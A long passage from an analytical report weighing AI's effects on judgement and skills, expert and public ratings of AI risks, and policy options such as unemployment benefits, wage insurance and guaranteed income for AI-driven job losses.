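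AI persuasion can also work against stagnation. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. An unpopular campaign with a good cause and little money might benefit more from a cheap persuader than a government that already has television channels would. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which chatbots talked people out of conspiracy beliefs, and other research in which chatbots talked people into them. Whether AI leaves people better informed depends on whether its claims are more accurate than those in the leaflets, adverts and speeches it replaces.

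### Do people lose skills they stop using?

Some of the best evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopies, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel and software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one growth of a type that can become cancerous.

In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the share finding at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4 per cent of 648. The doctors seemed to have become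 worse at working without AI within months of its introduction.

The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so something other than AI might explain the result. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the centres introduced AI (Science Media Centre España, 2025). Busier doctors may have looked less carefully.

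A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after the use of AI. They counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
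| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better with AI. Their detection rate after AI was removed looks higher than their rate before it was introduced, but the difference almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctors had carried out the examinations. For the experienced doctors, the data are consistent with a modest decline, but not with one as large as in Poland. Their odds of finding a polyp after AI was removed were between 0.76 and 1.12 times the earlier odds, while the Polish estimate was 0.69. The trial was small, and three of the less experienced doctors carried out 25 or fewer examinations after AI was removed. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained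 with AI performed better later, but they studied only six doctors.

Patients may not mind if doctors lose a skill when a machine does the same task well. In the Danish trial *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, doctors found adenomas in 59.1 per cent of patients when they used AI and 46.6 per cent when they did not. The loss of skill would matter if the AI failed or if doctors could no longer tell when it was wrong.

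Moral deskilling might be harder to correct, because a laboratory can confirm whether the tissue a doctor removed was an adenoma, but there is no comparable test of whether a judge's sentence was fair. Among these studies, only the small one by Orzeszko and colleagues covered people who had used AI in their initial training, and none covered moral decisions.

### Knowledge that nobody replenishes

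Even if every user of AI made better decisions, society could come to know less. Acemoglu and colleagues model how this might happen. A good decision needs general knowledge, such as how shares and bonds work, and knowledge of one's own situation, such as a planned retirement date. People who study for a decision learn about both, and some of the general knowledge they gain spreads to others. AI that gives good personal advice removes much of their reason to study. They are better off without the effort, but nobody replaces the general knowledge they would have shared.

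A simplified version with invented numbers shows how people could get stuck. Suppose a decision is worth:

> 100 × general knowledge × personal knowledge

Studying costs 30 and raises personal knowledge from 0.2 to 0.8. With AI, studying raises it from 0.7 to 0.9. If nobody studies, general knowledge shrinks by 10 per cent a year.

| | Before AI | First year with AI | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
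| General knowledge | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Result with study, minus its cost | 34 | 42 | 13 |
| Result without study | 16 | 56 | 33 |
| What people choose | Study | Don't study | Don't study |

In the first year, AI raises everyone's result from 34 to 56. After five years the result is 33, slightly worse than before AI, although the advice is as good as ever. Switching off the AI would no longer help, because studying would now add only 28 to the value of a decision and still cost 30. Acemoglu and colleagues call the end of this process "knowledge collapse". In their model it happens if AI advice is accurate enough and people readily give up studying when they have less reason to study. Moderately accurate AI can then be better for society in the long run than very accurate AI.

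The result therefore depends heavily on how readily people give up studying. If the burden of studying were only 10 in the example, people would keep studying even with AI, because it would still add 16. Nobody has measured how readily people give up studying in real decisions, which is one of five objections in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026). Another is that AI may produce general knowledge itself. Acemoglu and colleagues allow for this in an extension of their model and find that some general knowledge then always survives, but people still study less. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations. In real life, older people pass on what they know, and some would keep learning and teaching even if the burden outweighed the benefit to them.

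There are signs of the first step. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites a 25 per cent decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, and Acemoglu and colleagues believe people turned to AI instead. They also cite a study that found people read and wrote less on Wikipedia about subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. But many of the missing questions may have been routine and already answered. A better sign of collapse would be programmers failing to solve new problems because nobody had published a solution.

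AI can also spread knowledge between people. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a company where AI helped customer-service staff by giving them relevant background information, and Hackenburg and colleagues mention evidence that people improved at board games after exposure to AI that could beat the best players. Hackenburg and colleagues had less success when they tried to teach elite debaters by example. The debaters spent about eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place. Afterwards they made 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation but were not significantly more persuasive.

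### From individual users to a whole civilisation

The studies give moderate support to the claim that AI can weaken an individual's judgement in particular situations, but very little to the claim that it will halt a civilisation's moral development. To halt it, AI's effects would have to last, reach the people who influence moral change, and outweigh everything else that changes moral opinion, including wars, books, religions and personal experience.

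There is little evidence that the effects last. Hackenburg and colleagues followed people for up to ten months and found that most of the effect had gone. That is only partly reassuring, because their participants had a single conversation on the topic. Someone who consults AI every day might hear the same view again before the first effect faded.

The loop that Qiu and colleagues describe makes people agree with one another, while flattery can leave both sides of a quarrel more certain that they are right. If the two were equally common, their effects might partly cancel out in surveys of opinion and still do damage together. Moral progress needs some people who hold unusual views, which lock-in would make rarer, and others who are willing to admit a mistake, which flattery would discourage.

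Measures of AI's average effect on belief could miss the small groups that first take up a cause. A small committee, most of them Quakers, began the national campaign against the British slave trade in 1787, but their views would barely have shown up in a survey of typical opinion a few years earlier. AI could make most people's essays more alike without affecting such a minority. It could also help its members find each other and write better pamphlets. Or it might settle their first doubts about an accepted practice so easily that they never organise against it.

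Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies are best placed to run long experiments, because they can give different versions of a chatbot to randomly chosen users. Independent researchers could run similar experiments with a browser extension that changes a chatbot's answers. Such a trial could follow people for several years and record whether those who began with unusual moral views kept them, and whether others adopted them.

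## How experts and the public rate these harms

Governments and funders can't wait several years for such trials before choosing which harms to work on, so many rely on expert opinion. Most expert surveys ask about AI as a whole, for example whether it will do more good than harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) instead reports a survey in which 272 specialists in AI risk compared 24 risks. Two are close to economic disruption and power concentration. None is moral stagnation, although several touch on it.

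### Three rounds of questions

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to contradict a famous colleague, and sharing reasons exposes misunderstandings that would otherwise look like disagreements. The experts gave their first ratings in September 2025 and could revise them in October and November. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

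Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. They came from 37 countries, but 79 per cent were from Europe or North America, and only nine said they worked for a leading AI company. Each expert chose the risks they knew about and rated the severity of only those. Eighty claimed expertise in what the study calls power centralization and 66 in inequality and unemployment.

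For each risk, experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. They did this once assuming no new measures against AI risks ("business as usual") and once assuming that governments and organisations made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce them ("pragmatic mitigations").

Saeri and colleagues then numbered the levels from 1 to 5 and calculated each risk's mean severity. Suppose an expert gives a risk a 4 per cent chance of negligible harm, 13 per cent of minor harm, 33 per cent of substantial harm, 32 per cent of severe harm and 18 per cent of catastrophic harm. The mean severity is:

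> (0.04 × 1) + (0.13 × 2) + (0.33 × 3) + (0.32 × 4) + (0.18 × 5) = 3.47

### The panel's ratings

Power centralization ranked fourth among the 24 risks, with a mean severity of 3.47. The table shows the top five under business as usual, and its last column gives the chance of catastrophe with pragmatic mitigations.

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval | Chance with mitigations |
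|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

The order means little because only 0.02 points separate the first four risks. The interval for power centralization contains the central estimates for all five. It reflects only how much the average might have changed with a different group of similar experts, so it would not widen if all of them shared the same mistake.

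The risk of inequality and unemployment did not reach the top five, but the panel gave it an 11 per cent chance of catastrophe even with mitigations, the same as power centralization. Without mitigations, its chance was probably between 11 and 19 per cent, because mitigations lowered the expected severity of every risk, and the largest falls in the chance of catastrophe, for other risks, were 8 to 10 percentage points. Most of that range lies inside the interval for power centralization. The panel's estimates therefore give little reason to think that either harm is much more likely than the other to become catastrophic by 2030.

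Power centralization stands out more clearly in a separate question, which asked all 272 experts to name up to three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, named by 26.8 per cent of the experts, and power centralization came second, named by 23.5 per cent. If the experts had spread their choices evenly, each risk would have been named by at most 12.5 per cent.

Competitive dynamics, meaning a race between companies or states that leads them to release unsafe systems, is an odd entry in the table because it causes most of its harm through other risks. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Burnham quotes Peter Slattery, one of the study's authors, who calls it "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". A race that led to a cyberattack could count under both headings. Because of this overlap, which Bales's model of interacting harms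 would suggest, the probabilities in the table should not be added together.

Saeri and colleagues warn against a similar mistake. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. If 18 risks each had exactly that chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be:

> 1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85 per cent

The risks are not independent, so the ratings imply a lower figure, but it can't be lower than the highest figure for any single risk, 21.5 per cent. That is a very high chance within five years for anything most people would call a catastrophe, so it matters what the experts counted as one.

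### What the panel counted as a catastrophe

The scale covered ten kinds of harm, and three of them show how it worked:

| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1–99 | $1 million–$100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million–$10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million | $100 billion–$10 trillion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

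A financial loss of $100 billion is large, but it is less than 1 per cent of the $13 trillion US mortgage market, and a slump like the one Citrini imagined would cost many times more. One expert on the panel objected that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, their lost pay alone would reach the catastrophic level:

> 1,000,000 × $100,000 = $100 billion

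The same expert pointed out that this could happen even if society benefited overall. The engineers might find better jobs the following year, and their former customers might have gained more than the engineers lost. The scale seems to measure the loss without subtracting either gain.

For power concentration, the scale has the opposite fault. An authoritarian takeover of one country counts as only "severe", the same level as a $100 million loss. Authoritarian lock-in counts as catastrophic, but so does a $100 billion loss that an economy might recover from in a few years. Saeri and colleagues concede that lock-in may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to the one million at which the top level begins. Anyone who accepts that comparison can't use the panel's figure of 11 per cent for each risk as evidence that the two have similar expected harm.

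The study defines power centralization as AI-driven concentration of "power and resources", including an unfair distribution of benefits and greater inequality, so the 18 per cent is not an estimate of the chance of a coup or a dictatorship. One expert justified a high rating by citing the ten largest companies' share of the S&P 500, which they put at 38 per cent. Another described big AI companies driving smaller ones out of business, with losses of $100 million to $10 billion for investors and lenders. Neither outcome would stop a court or an electorate from restraining the government. Other experts described political dangers, such as AI companies selling data to a government that used it for surveillance, but the average combines ratings based on all these scenarios.

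Mean severity also distorts comparisons because it treats every step on the scale as equal. Suppose one risk is certain to cause substantial harm, such as 50 deaths, while another is equally likely to cause negligible harm or catastrophic harm (more than a million deaths). Both have a mean severity of 3, but the second has far more expected deaths. The chance of catastrophe is a better guide to expected harm, although it doesn't distinguish a million deaths from a billion.

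### The entries nearest to stagnation

Three of the 24 risks most resemble the stagnation that Vallor and MacAskill fear. Loss of human agency covers people handing important decisions to AI and becoming less able to think for themselves. Loss of consensus reality covers personalised misinformation that leaves people without a shared view of the facts. Devaluation of human effort includes the danger that AI-generated work makes culture more uniform. None of them ranked in the top five for severity, and with mitigations each had between a 5 and 10 per cent chance of catastrophe.

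These figures are very weak evidence about moral stagnation, because the experts' comments are mostly about other things. One expert explained their rating for devaluation of human effort by citing unemployed software-engineering graduates and crashes involving self-driving features. Both could happen in a society making rapid moral progress. An expert commenting on loss of human agency expected severe harm mainly from suicides among people who rely on AI for emotional support.

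Another expert on human agency, whose view was much closer to the philosophical argument, set the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent under business as usual and 5 per cent with mitigations, because gradual disempowerment and the lock-in of values could cause failures that cheap safeguards seldom address. A colleague expected loss of agency to be highly neglected for the next five years, even though those years might offer the best chance of preventing the worst outcomes. This is a reason to start work now, even though the harm may not be visible by 2030.

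The panel defines loss of consensus reality as AI dividing people into groups that believe different things. This is almost the reverse of the lock-in that Qiu and colleagues describe, in which AI leads everyone to the same false belief. About 22 per cent of the experts chose loss of consensus reality as a top concern, as many as chose dangerous capabilities, but this shows only that they worry about AI's effect on public debate. A measure against filter bubbles could make lock-in worse if it gave everyone the same answers.

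Overreliance on AI, another neighbouring risk, came eighth among the experts' top concerns but only twentieth for mean severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may worry more about visible risks outside their own field, or that the experts care about something the scale doesn't measure. The comments make the second explanation plausible. One expert feared that critical judgement would erode silently, that the erosion would reinforce itself, and that it would be very hard to reverse once institutions depended on AI. The scale has columns for deaths, money, rights, democracy and privacy, but none for the loss of judgement, moral understanding or cultural variety. An expert who considered such a loss terrible would have had to rate it under one of the existing columns.

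The scale also omits harm to animals and AI systems. Experts gave a low rating to a risk called AI welfare, but many found the question confusing, and Saeri and colleagues left the results out of their main charts. They caution that the low rating does not show that experts thought the risk unimportant. These omissions matter because the case for treating stagnation as a separate danger is strongest when the victims are animals or AI systems.

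### A hint about tractability

Experts expected mitigations to reduce every risk but not all by the same proportion. Dividing the fall in the chance of catastrophe by its starting value gives a rough idea of how much of each risk they thought practical measures would remove:

| Risk | Share of the chance removed |
|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 58% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 43% |
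| Power centralization | 39% |

By this measure, power centralization is the hardest of the four to reduce. One expert argued that the organisations that build AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, which adds to their advantage. The differences are small, though, and the figures with mitigations are rounded. If the true value for power centralization were 10.5 instead of 11 per cent, the reduction would rise to 42 per cent, almost the same as for weapons and cyberattacks.

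These falls do not measure tractability, because the study described the mitigations in a single sentence, without giving their cost. An expert on unemployment might have imagined a retraining scheme, while an expert on power imagined the break-up of several companies. Experts might also have predicted a bigger fall for a risk because work against it had already begun, and a fall predicted for that reason would not show the value of doing more. Saeri and colleagues write in the paper that they did not ask how tractable each risk was or which remedies would work, although the project's web summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, presents some of the experts' comments as views on tractability.

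For nearly all the risks, the experts gave most responsibility for addressing them to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They thought users and the wider public were the most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues compare this to aviation, where passengers bear the danger but engineers and regulators are responsible for preventing crashes.

The comparison with airlines works badly for power concentration, because an airline gains nothing from a crash, whereas an AI company or a government could gain a great deal from concentrated power. If companies and governments are also mainly responsible for preventing it, someone else has to be able to check them. Experts disagreed about whether developers are responsible for job losses at all. One argued that a chatbot maker owes call-centre workers no more than a solar-panel manufacturer owes coal miners,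 and that the employer who adopts the chatbot should protect or retrain them.

### Experts and tested forecasters

People who study a danger for a living may overestimate it. They often choose the field because they are worried, and the most worried may be the most willing to answer a survey. Saeri and colleagues recruited some participants through a public form where anyone could nominate themselves. Of the 826 people they invited directly or through colleagues, only 20 per cent completed the survey.

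Forecasting tournaments offer a comparison because they include people whose past predictions have been checked against events. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that most "superforecasters" earned that name by finishing in the top 2 per cent for accuracy in one year of a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency, while others qualified through their results on a public forecasting site. Follow-up research found that superforecasters stayed accurate over several years of predicting world politics.

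Superforecasters usually expect less harm from AI than specialists do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI specialists put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while superforecasters put it at 0.38 per cent. Estimates of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 range from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent in such tournaments, compared with the Delphi panel's 13 to 22 per cent for its five most severe risks.

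Most of this last gap could come from definitions. The tournament counted only events that killed at least 800 million people, while the Delphi panel could count the loss of $100 billion. Specialists and superforecasters in the tournament answered the same questions, so definitions like these don't explain their disagreement. That disagreement suggests that the Delphi figures might be too high, but it can't show by how much, because extinction is a very different outcome from mass unemployment.

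Superforecasters also have a poor record on AI. In the same tournament, they gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6 per cent. AI reached it in July 2025. Skill at predicting elections and wars may not carry over to a technology that improves this fast. Economic disruption and power concentration both depend heavily on what AI can do, so people who underestimate its abilities may also underestimate these harms, though the first error doesn't prove the second.

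Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run LEAP, a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. One of its results shows how easily readers can misunderstand such surveys. The average expert expected 23 per cent of the panel to say in 2030 that "rapid" progress best described what had happened in AI, but the institute's report presented the figure in a way that made it look like the chance of rapid progress by 2030. A comment on the institute's forum post *Introducing LEAP* welcomes a correction to that presentation.

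Two forecasters could both answer 23 per cent for different reasons. One might be sure that progress will be moderate but expect 23 per cent of members to call it rapid. The other might see a 23 per cent chance of progress so fast that every member calls it rapid. The second forecaster has much more reason to fear sudden job losses or a company with an overwhelming lead.

AI researchers' forecasts of automation also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In the autumn of 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast was a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, and the same chance that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2116. The 69-year gap is hard to explain, because a machine that can do every task better than a person should be able to do every job.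 Anyone who uses such surveys to estimate when economic disruption will arrive could therefore get very different dates depending on which question they use.

### AI researchers and the public

The AI Impacts survey is older than the Delphi study and asked a less demanding question, but it covered people who build AI and had not specialised in its dangers. It described 11 scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. For these five, the table shows the share of researchers who answered "substantial" or "extreme":

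| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information | 86% |
| AI manipulates public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their people | 73% |
| Dangerous groups use AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

Authoritarian control and economic inequality were only two points apart, and the Delphi panel later gave power centralization and inequality the same chance of catastrophe with mitigations. The two surveys covered different people and periods, so their agreement is some evidence that experts consider neither harm remote, but it doesn't show that the harms are equally bad. Worsening inequality is much less severe than a general slump, and a ruler who uses AI to control people may have held power long before AI existed.

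Both surveys also put false information near the top. False information would make it harder for voters to notice a power grab and for moral arguments to change minds. A funder who accepts the argument about which links to break first could therefore prioritize the quality of public information without deciding which of the three harms is worst.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written for governments by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews evidence but does not rank risks. It classes risks to labour markets and human autonomy as systemic, meaning that they arise from widespread use of AI. It finds that economists disagree about how large the effects on jobs will be. On autonomy, it describes early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking. This evidence is a reason to take Vallor's argument about individuals seriously,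 but it does not cover the moral development of a whole society.

The American public worries more about jobs than AI experts do. In a Pew Research Center report of April 2025, 64 per cent of US adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, compared with 39 per cent of the AI experts surveyed. The experts may understand the technology better, but many work in the industry and are unlikely to be the first to lose their jobs, and neither group has seen an economy in which AI can do most office work.

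Many Americans worry about AI's effects on both jobs and politics. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of August 2025, 71 per cent were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 77 per cent that someone would use it to cause political chaos. Respondents could express concern about both, so the poll doesn't show which they would address first. Concern about political chaos also differs from concern about power concentration, since a government with a loyal automated army might concentrate power while promising to end the chaos.

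Some polls ask the public about something close to moral and cultural stagnation. In a Pew survey of June 2025, 53 per cent of Americans said AI would make people worse at thinking creatively, and only 16 per cent said it would make them better. These answers are weak evidence of what will happen, since people made similar predictions about television. But they show that many people with no interest in the philosophy of the distant future already expect AI to harm people's mental abilities. The question is an imperfect measure of concern about moral stagnation, because someone can think creatively without questioning the moral beliefs they grew up with.

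## What can be done about job losses and financial crises

The main reason to think that economic disruption is the most tractable of the three harms is that governments have experience responding to it. If mass unemployment occurred, they could cut interest rates, pay benefits and lend to struggling banks, all of which they have done before. They would hardly know how to begin preventing moral stagnation.

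Tractability depends on how much extra effort would help. Finance ministries, central banks and thousands of economists already work on recessions, so one more economist might achieve little. Governments also designed most of their tools for workers who would find similar jobs once a recession ended, and AI might leave no similar jobs.

### Interest rates and rescues

Central banks usually respond to a slump by cutting interest rates, which makes borrowing cheaper for households and companies. In a displacement spiral, this would help some people with mortgages. Someone who refinanced $500,000 over thirty years at 4 per cent instead of 7 per cent would save about $11,000 a year. That could be enough for a couple who had lost part of one salary, but it would do little for Citrini's product manager, whose pay fell by $135,000 and who would struggle to find a lender willing to refinance. Lower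 rates also make data centres cheaper to build, which could speed up the automation causing the layoffs.

Central banks are better at stopping a financial panic. In March 2020 the Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate by 1.5 percentage points in two weeks, then promised to buy companies' bonds. Investors calmed down before it had bought any. A similar promise could help the insurers in Citrini's scenario if they had to sell sound assets in a market with no buyers. But it could not restore the value of a $5 billion loan to a software company whose customers had left for good. Either the lenders or taxpayers would bear that loss.

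Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'* describes a resolution, drafted by House Democrats in October 2026, that opposes rescuing AI companies or their lenders and calls for helping ordinary Americans instead. The two would be hard to separate if the lenders included life insurers that held ordinary Americans' savings. Regulators could reduce this problem in advance by making lenders hold more capital and disclose their AI loans. According to the draft, the financing terms of many data centres are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how large the losses might be. Disclosure would help whether the crash came from AI replacing workers or from the technology falling short of expectations.

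### Replacing lost pay

Unemployment benefits are an automatic stabiliser, meaning that spending on them rises in a slump without a new law. They counter the spiral directly by helping people who lose their jobs to keep spending. In the earlier example, workers lose $30 million and total demand falls by $12 million. Suppose the government paid the workers half their lost wages and they spent 90 per cent of that. If it borrowed the $15 million, the workers' extra spending of $13.5 million would more than offset the fall in demand. If it instead taxed the people who had gained, who spend half of what they receive, their spending would drop by $7.5 million and the policy would offset only half the fall.

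The pandemic showed how quickly a government can get money to people. The US Congress passed its first large package on 27 March 2020, two weeks after the president declared a national emergency. It added $600 a week to unemployment benefits and gave most adults $1,200, and the first payments arrived in mid-April. During the pandemic, governments in the United States paid roughly $900 billion in unemployment benefits and more than $800 billion in direct payments, which together came to nearly 4 per cent of the country's output over two years. Unemployment reached 14.8 per cent in April 2020, yet the poverty rate fell from 11.8 per cent in 2019 to 9.1 per cent in 2020 on the Census Bureau measure that counts such payments.

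This is the best evidence that economic disruption is tractable, but the response had serious faults. The extra $600 expired in July 2020, and Congress took until late December to agree on a smaller replacement. Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework (2026) points out that many states' old computer systems could not handle the number of claims and that states took months to set up emergency extensions. Federal auditors later estimated that fraudsters had taken $100 billion to $135 billion. Inflation also passed 9 per cent in 2022, partly because people had money to spend on goods that factories and ports could not supply. Inflation would be a smaller danger in a displacement spiral, because AI would keep producing while customers were scarce.

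Ordinary benefits are much less generous. Only about one in four unemployed Americans receives them, according to *AI Is Changing Work*, an opinion article in Common Dreams. Florida pays at most $275 a week for 12 weeks, according to *The Federal Safety Net Isn't Ready for Artificial Intelligence* in The New York Times. Citrini's product manager would receive at most $3,300 in total there, less than a week of the old salary. Many Americans also lose their health insurance when they lose their jobs. According to an article in the Miami Herald, this is a bigger obstacle than any problem in the labour market itself.

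Unemployment insurance is particularly ill-suited to the clearest harm so far, the fall in entry-level hiring, because most recent graduates haven't worked long enough to qualify for benefits.

Senator Ron Wyden and three other Democrats proposed expanding unemployment benefits in October 2026. Their bill would cover more kinds of workers and set federal minimum standards (Blake 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). It would also pay benefits for 52 weeks, twice the usual maximum, once unemployment reached 8.5 per cent. Anthropic cites research that found little sign in the Great Recession or the pandemic that longer benefits discourage people from looking for work, which is the common objection to them.

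### Wage insurance and retraining

Wage insurance pays people who find a new job at lower pay. Brookings' *Wage insurance* (2016) gives the example of a scheme that covers half the loss, up to $200 a week. Someone who used to earn $800 a week and now earns $400 would receive another $200.

The strongest evidence on wage insurance comes from Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme for people who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. The programme offered wage insurance only to workers aged 50 or over, so *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compares people just above and below that age. Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years and earned $18,000 (26 per cent) more over four years, according to a 2024 summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research. The scheme more than paid for itself,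 because people claimed unemployment benefits for less time and paid more tax.

It got people back to work sooner but did not raise employment four years after the job loss. Anthropic notes that results from Canada and Germany were less encouraging. In a displacement spiral, wage insurance could also push down pay for existing drivers and delivery workers by encouraging thousands of former professionals to take those jobs sooner.

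Evaluations of retraining reach different conclusions, largely because they follow workers for different lengths of time. The Century Foundation, which defends Trade Adjustment Assistance, describes an evaluation in which participants earned $3,000 a year less than other workers after four years. The Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* cites a 2012 evaluation as grounds for closing the programme. But participants could spend up to two years in full-time training, so a four-year comparison captures most of the cost and little of the benefit. A later study compared accepted and rejected applicants and found that those who trained earned $50,000 more over ten years. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) found that training and wage insurance may have similar long-run effects in Virginia.

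Solon and Gramm, who oppose a larger safety net, argue that past efforts to cushion such transitions did little for the people affected. The wage insurance results are evidence that this isn't always true. Their doubts are more reasonable about retraining for an AI economy, because anyone starting a two-year course has to guess what AI will still be unable to do when it ends. Short courses tied to a particular employer are less risky, and Anthropic cites evidence that they have raised incomes significantly.

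### A trial of $1,000 a month

Unconditional cash payments would reach people whom unemployment insurance misses, including graduates. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which charities gave 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years. A comparison group of 2,000 people received $50 a month. The larger payments raised household income by about 40 per cent.

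People who received $1,000 worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group, earned about $1,800 a year less, and were 4.1 percentage points less likely to be working or looking for work. These figures come from the January 2026 revision of *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*; the earlier version gave $1,500 and 2.0 points. By the end of the trial, 72 per cent of recipients had jobs, compared with 74 per cent of the comparison group, according to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*. Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure and did not find better jobs.

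For each dollar of cash a household received, its other income fell by about 28 cents, leaving it about 72 cents better off. Recipients saved very little of that, so most of the money would have supported demand. Working less is a problem when employers need staff, but *Resilient by Design*, an economist's plan for supporting displaced workers, points out that it matters much less if jobs are permanently scarce. Someone who chooses to work less might even free up a job for someone else.

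The trial can't show what a national scheme would do to prices, or how people would react to the taxes needed to fund it. Its participants were also poor, and a payment of $12,000 a year would replace only 9 per cent of what Citrini's product manager lost.

### What it would cost to replace half the lost pay

Suppose AI displaces 5 million American workers who earned $100,000 each, and the government replaces half their pay for a year:

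> 5,000,000 × $100,000 × ½ = $250 billion

In 2026, US output is about $32 trillion and federal revenue is about $5.6 trillion, so the benefits would cost 0.8 per cent of output or 4.5 per cent of revenue. The government would also lose payroll tax, which pays for pensions and older people's health care. Workers and employers together pay 15.3 per cent of wages in payroll tax, up to a limit well above $100,000, and nobody pays this tax on unemployment benefits.

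| Displaced workers | Half their lost pay | Payroll tax lost | Total | Share of output | Share of federal revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | $250bn | $77bn | $327bn | 1.0% | 5.8% |
| 16 million | $800bn | $245bn | $1,045bn | 3.3% | 19% |
| 40 million | $2,000bn | $612bn | $2,612bn | 8.2% | 47% |

The middle row uses JPMorgan's estimate of how many American white-collar roles AI could affect within five years. The table leaves out lost income tax, and it probably overstates the cost by assuming that nobody finds another job. For comparison, paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, or 10 per cent of output.

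The United States spent more than the first row in each year of the pandemic. The larger amounts would be very hard to raise from wages, because displacement adds claimants and removes taxpayers at the same time. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* calls this a "displacement time bomb". If d is the share of total pay that workers lose, the extra tax on everyone else's wages needed to replace half of it is:

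> 0.5 × d ÷ (1 − d)

The extra tax is 2.6 per cent of wages when workers lose 5 per cent of total pay, but 33 per cent when they lose 40 per cent, so a loss eight times as large makes the tax rate nearly thirteen times as high.

Owners would receive more of the economy's income, but the present tax system would collect too little from them. If AI cost 30 per cent of the wages it replaced in the first row, employers would save $350 billion. If they kept all of that as profit, the 21 per cent federal tax on corporate profits would raise $74 billion, slightly less than the lost payroll tax. Nothing would be left for benefits unless AI suppliers' profits or faster growth added a great deal of tax revenue.

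Faster growth from AI may help public finances less than people expect. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, imagine that AI raises productivity growth by half a percentage point a year and everybody gains in proportion. After thirty years, output is 16 per cent higher than it would otherwise be, and federal debt is lower by 39 per cent of output. But 30 of those 39 points come from public spending growing more slowly than the economy, and only 2 from revenue growing faster than output. A government that let benefits keep up with incomes would lose much of the improvement.

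### Taxing AI or owning part of it

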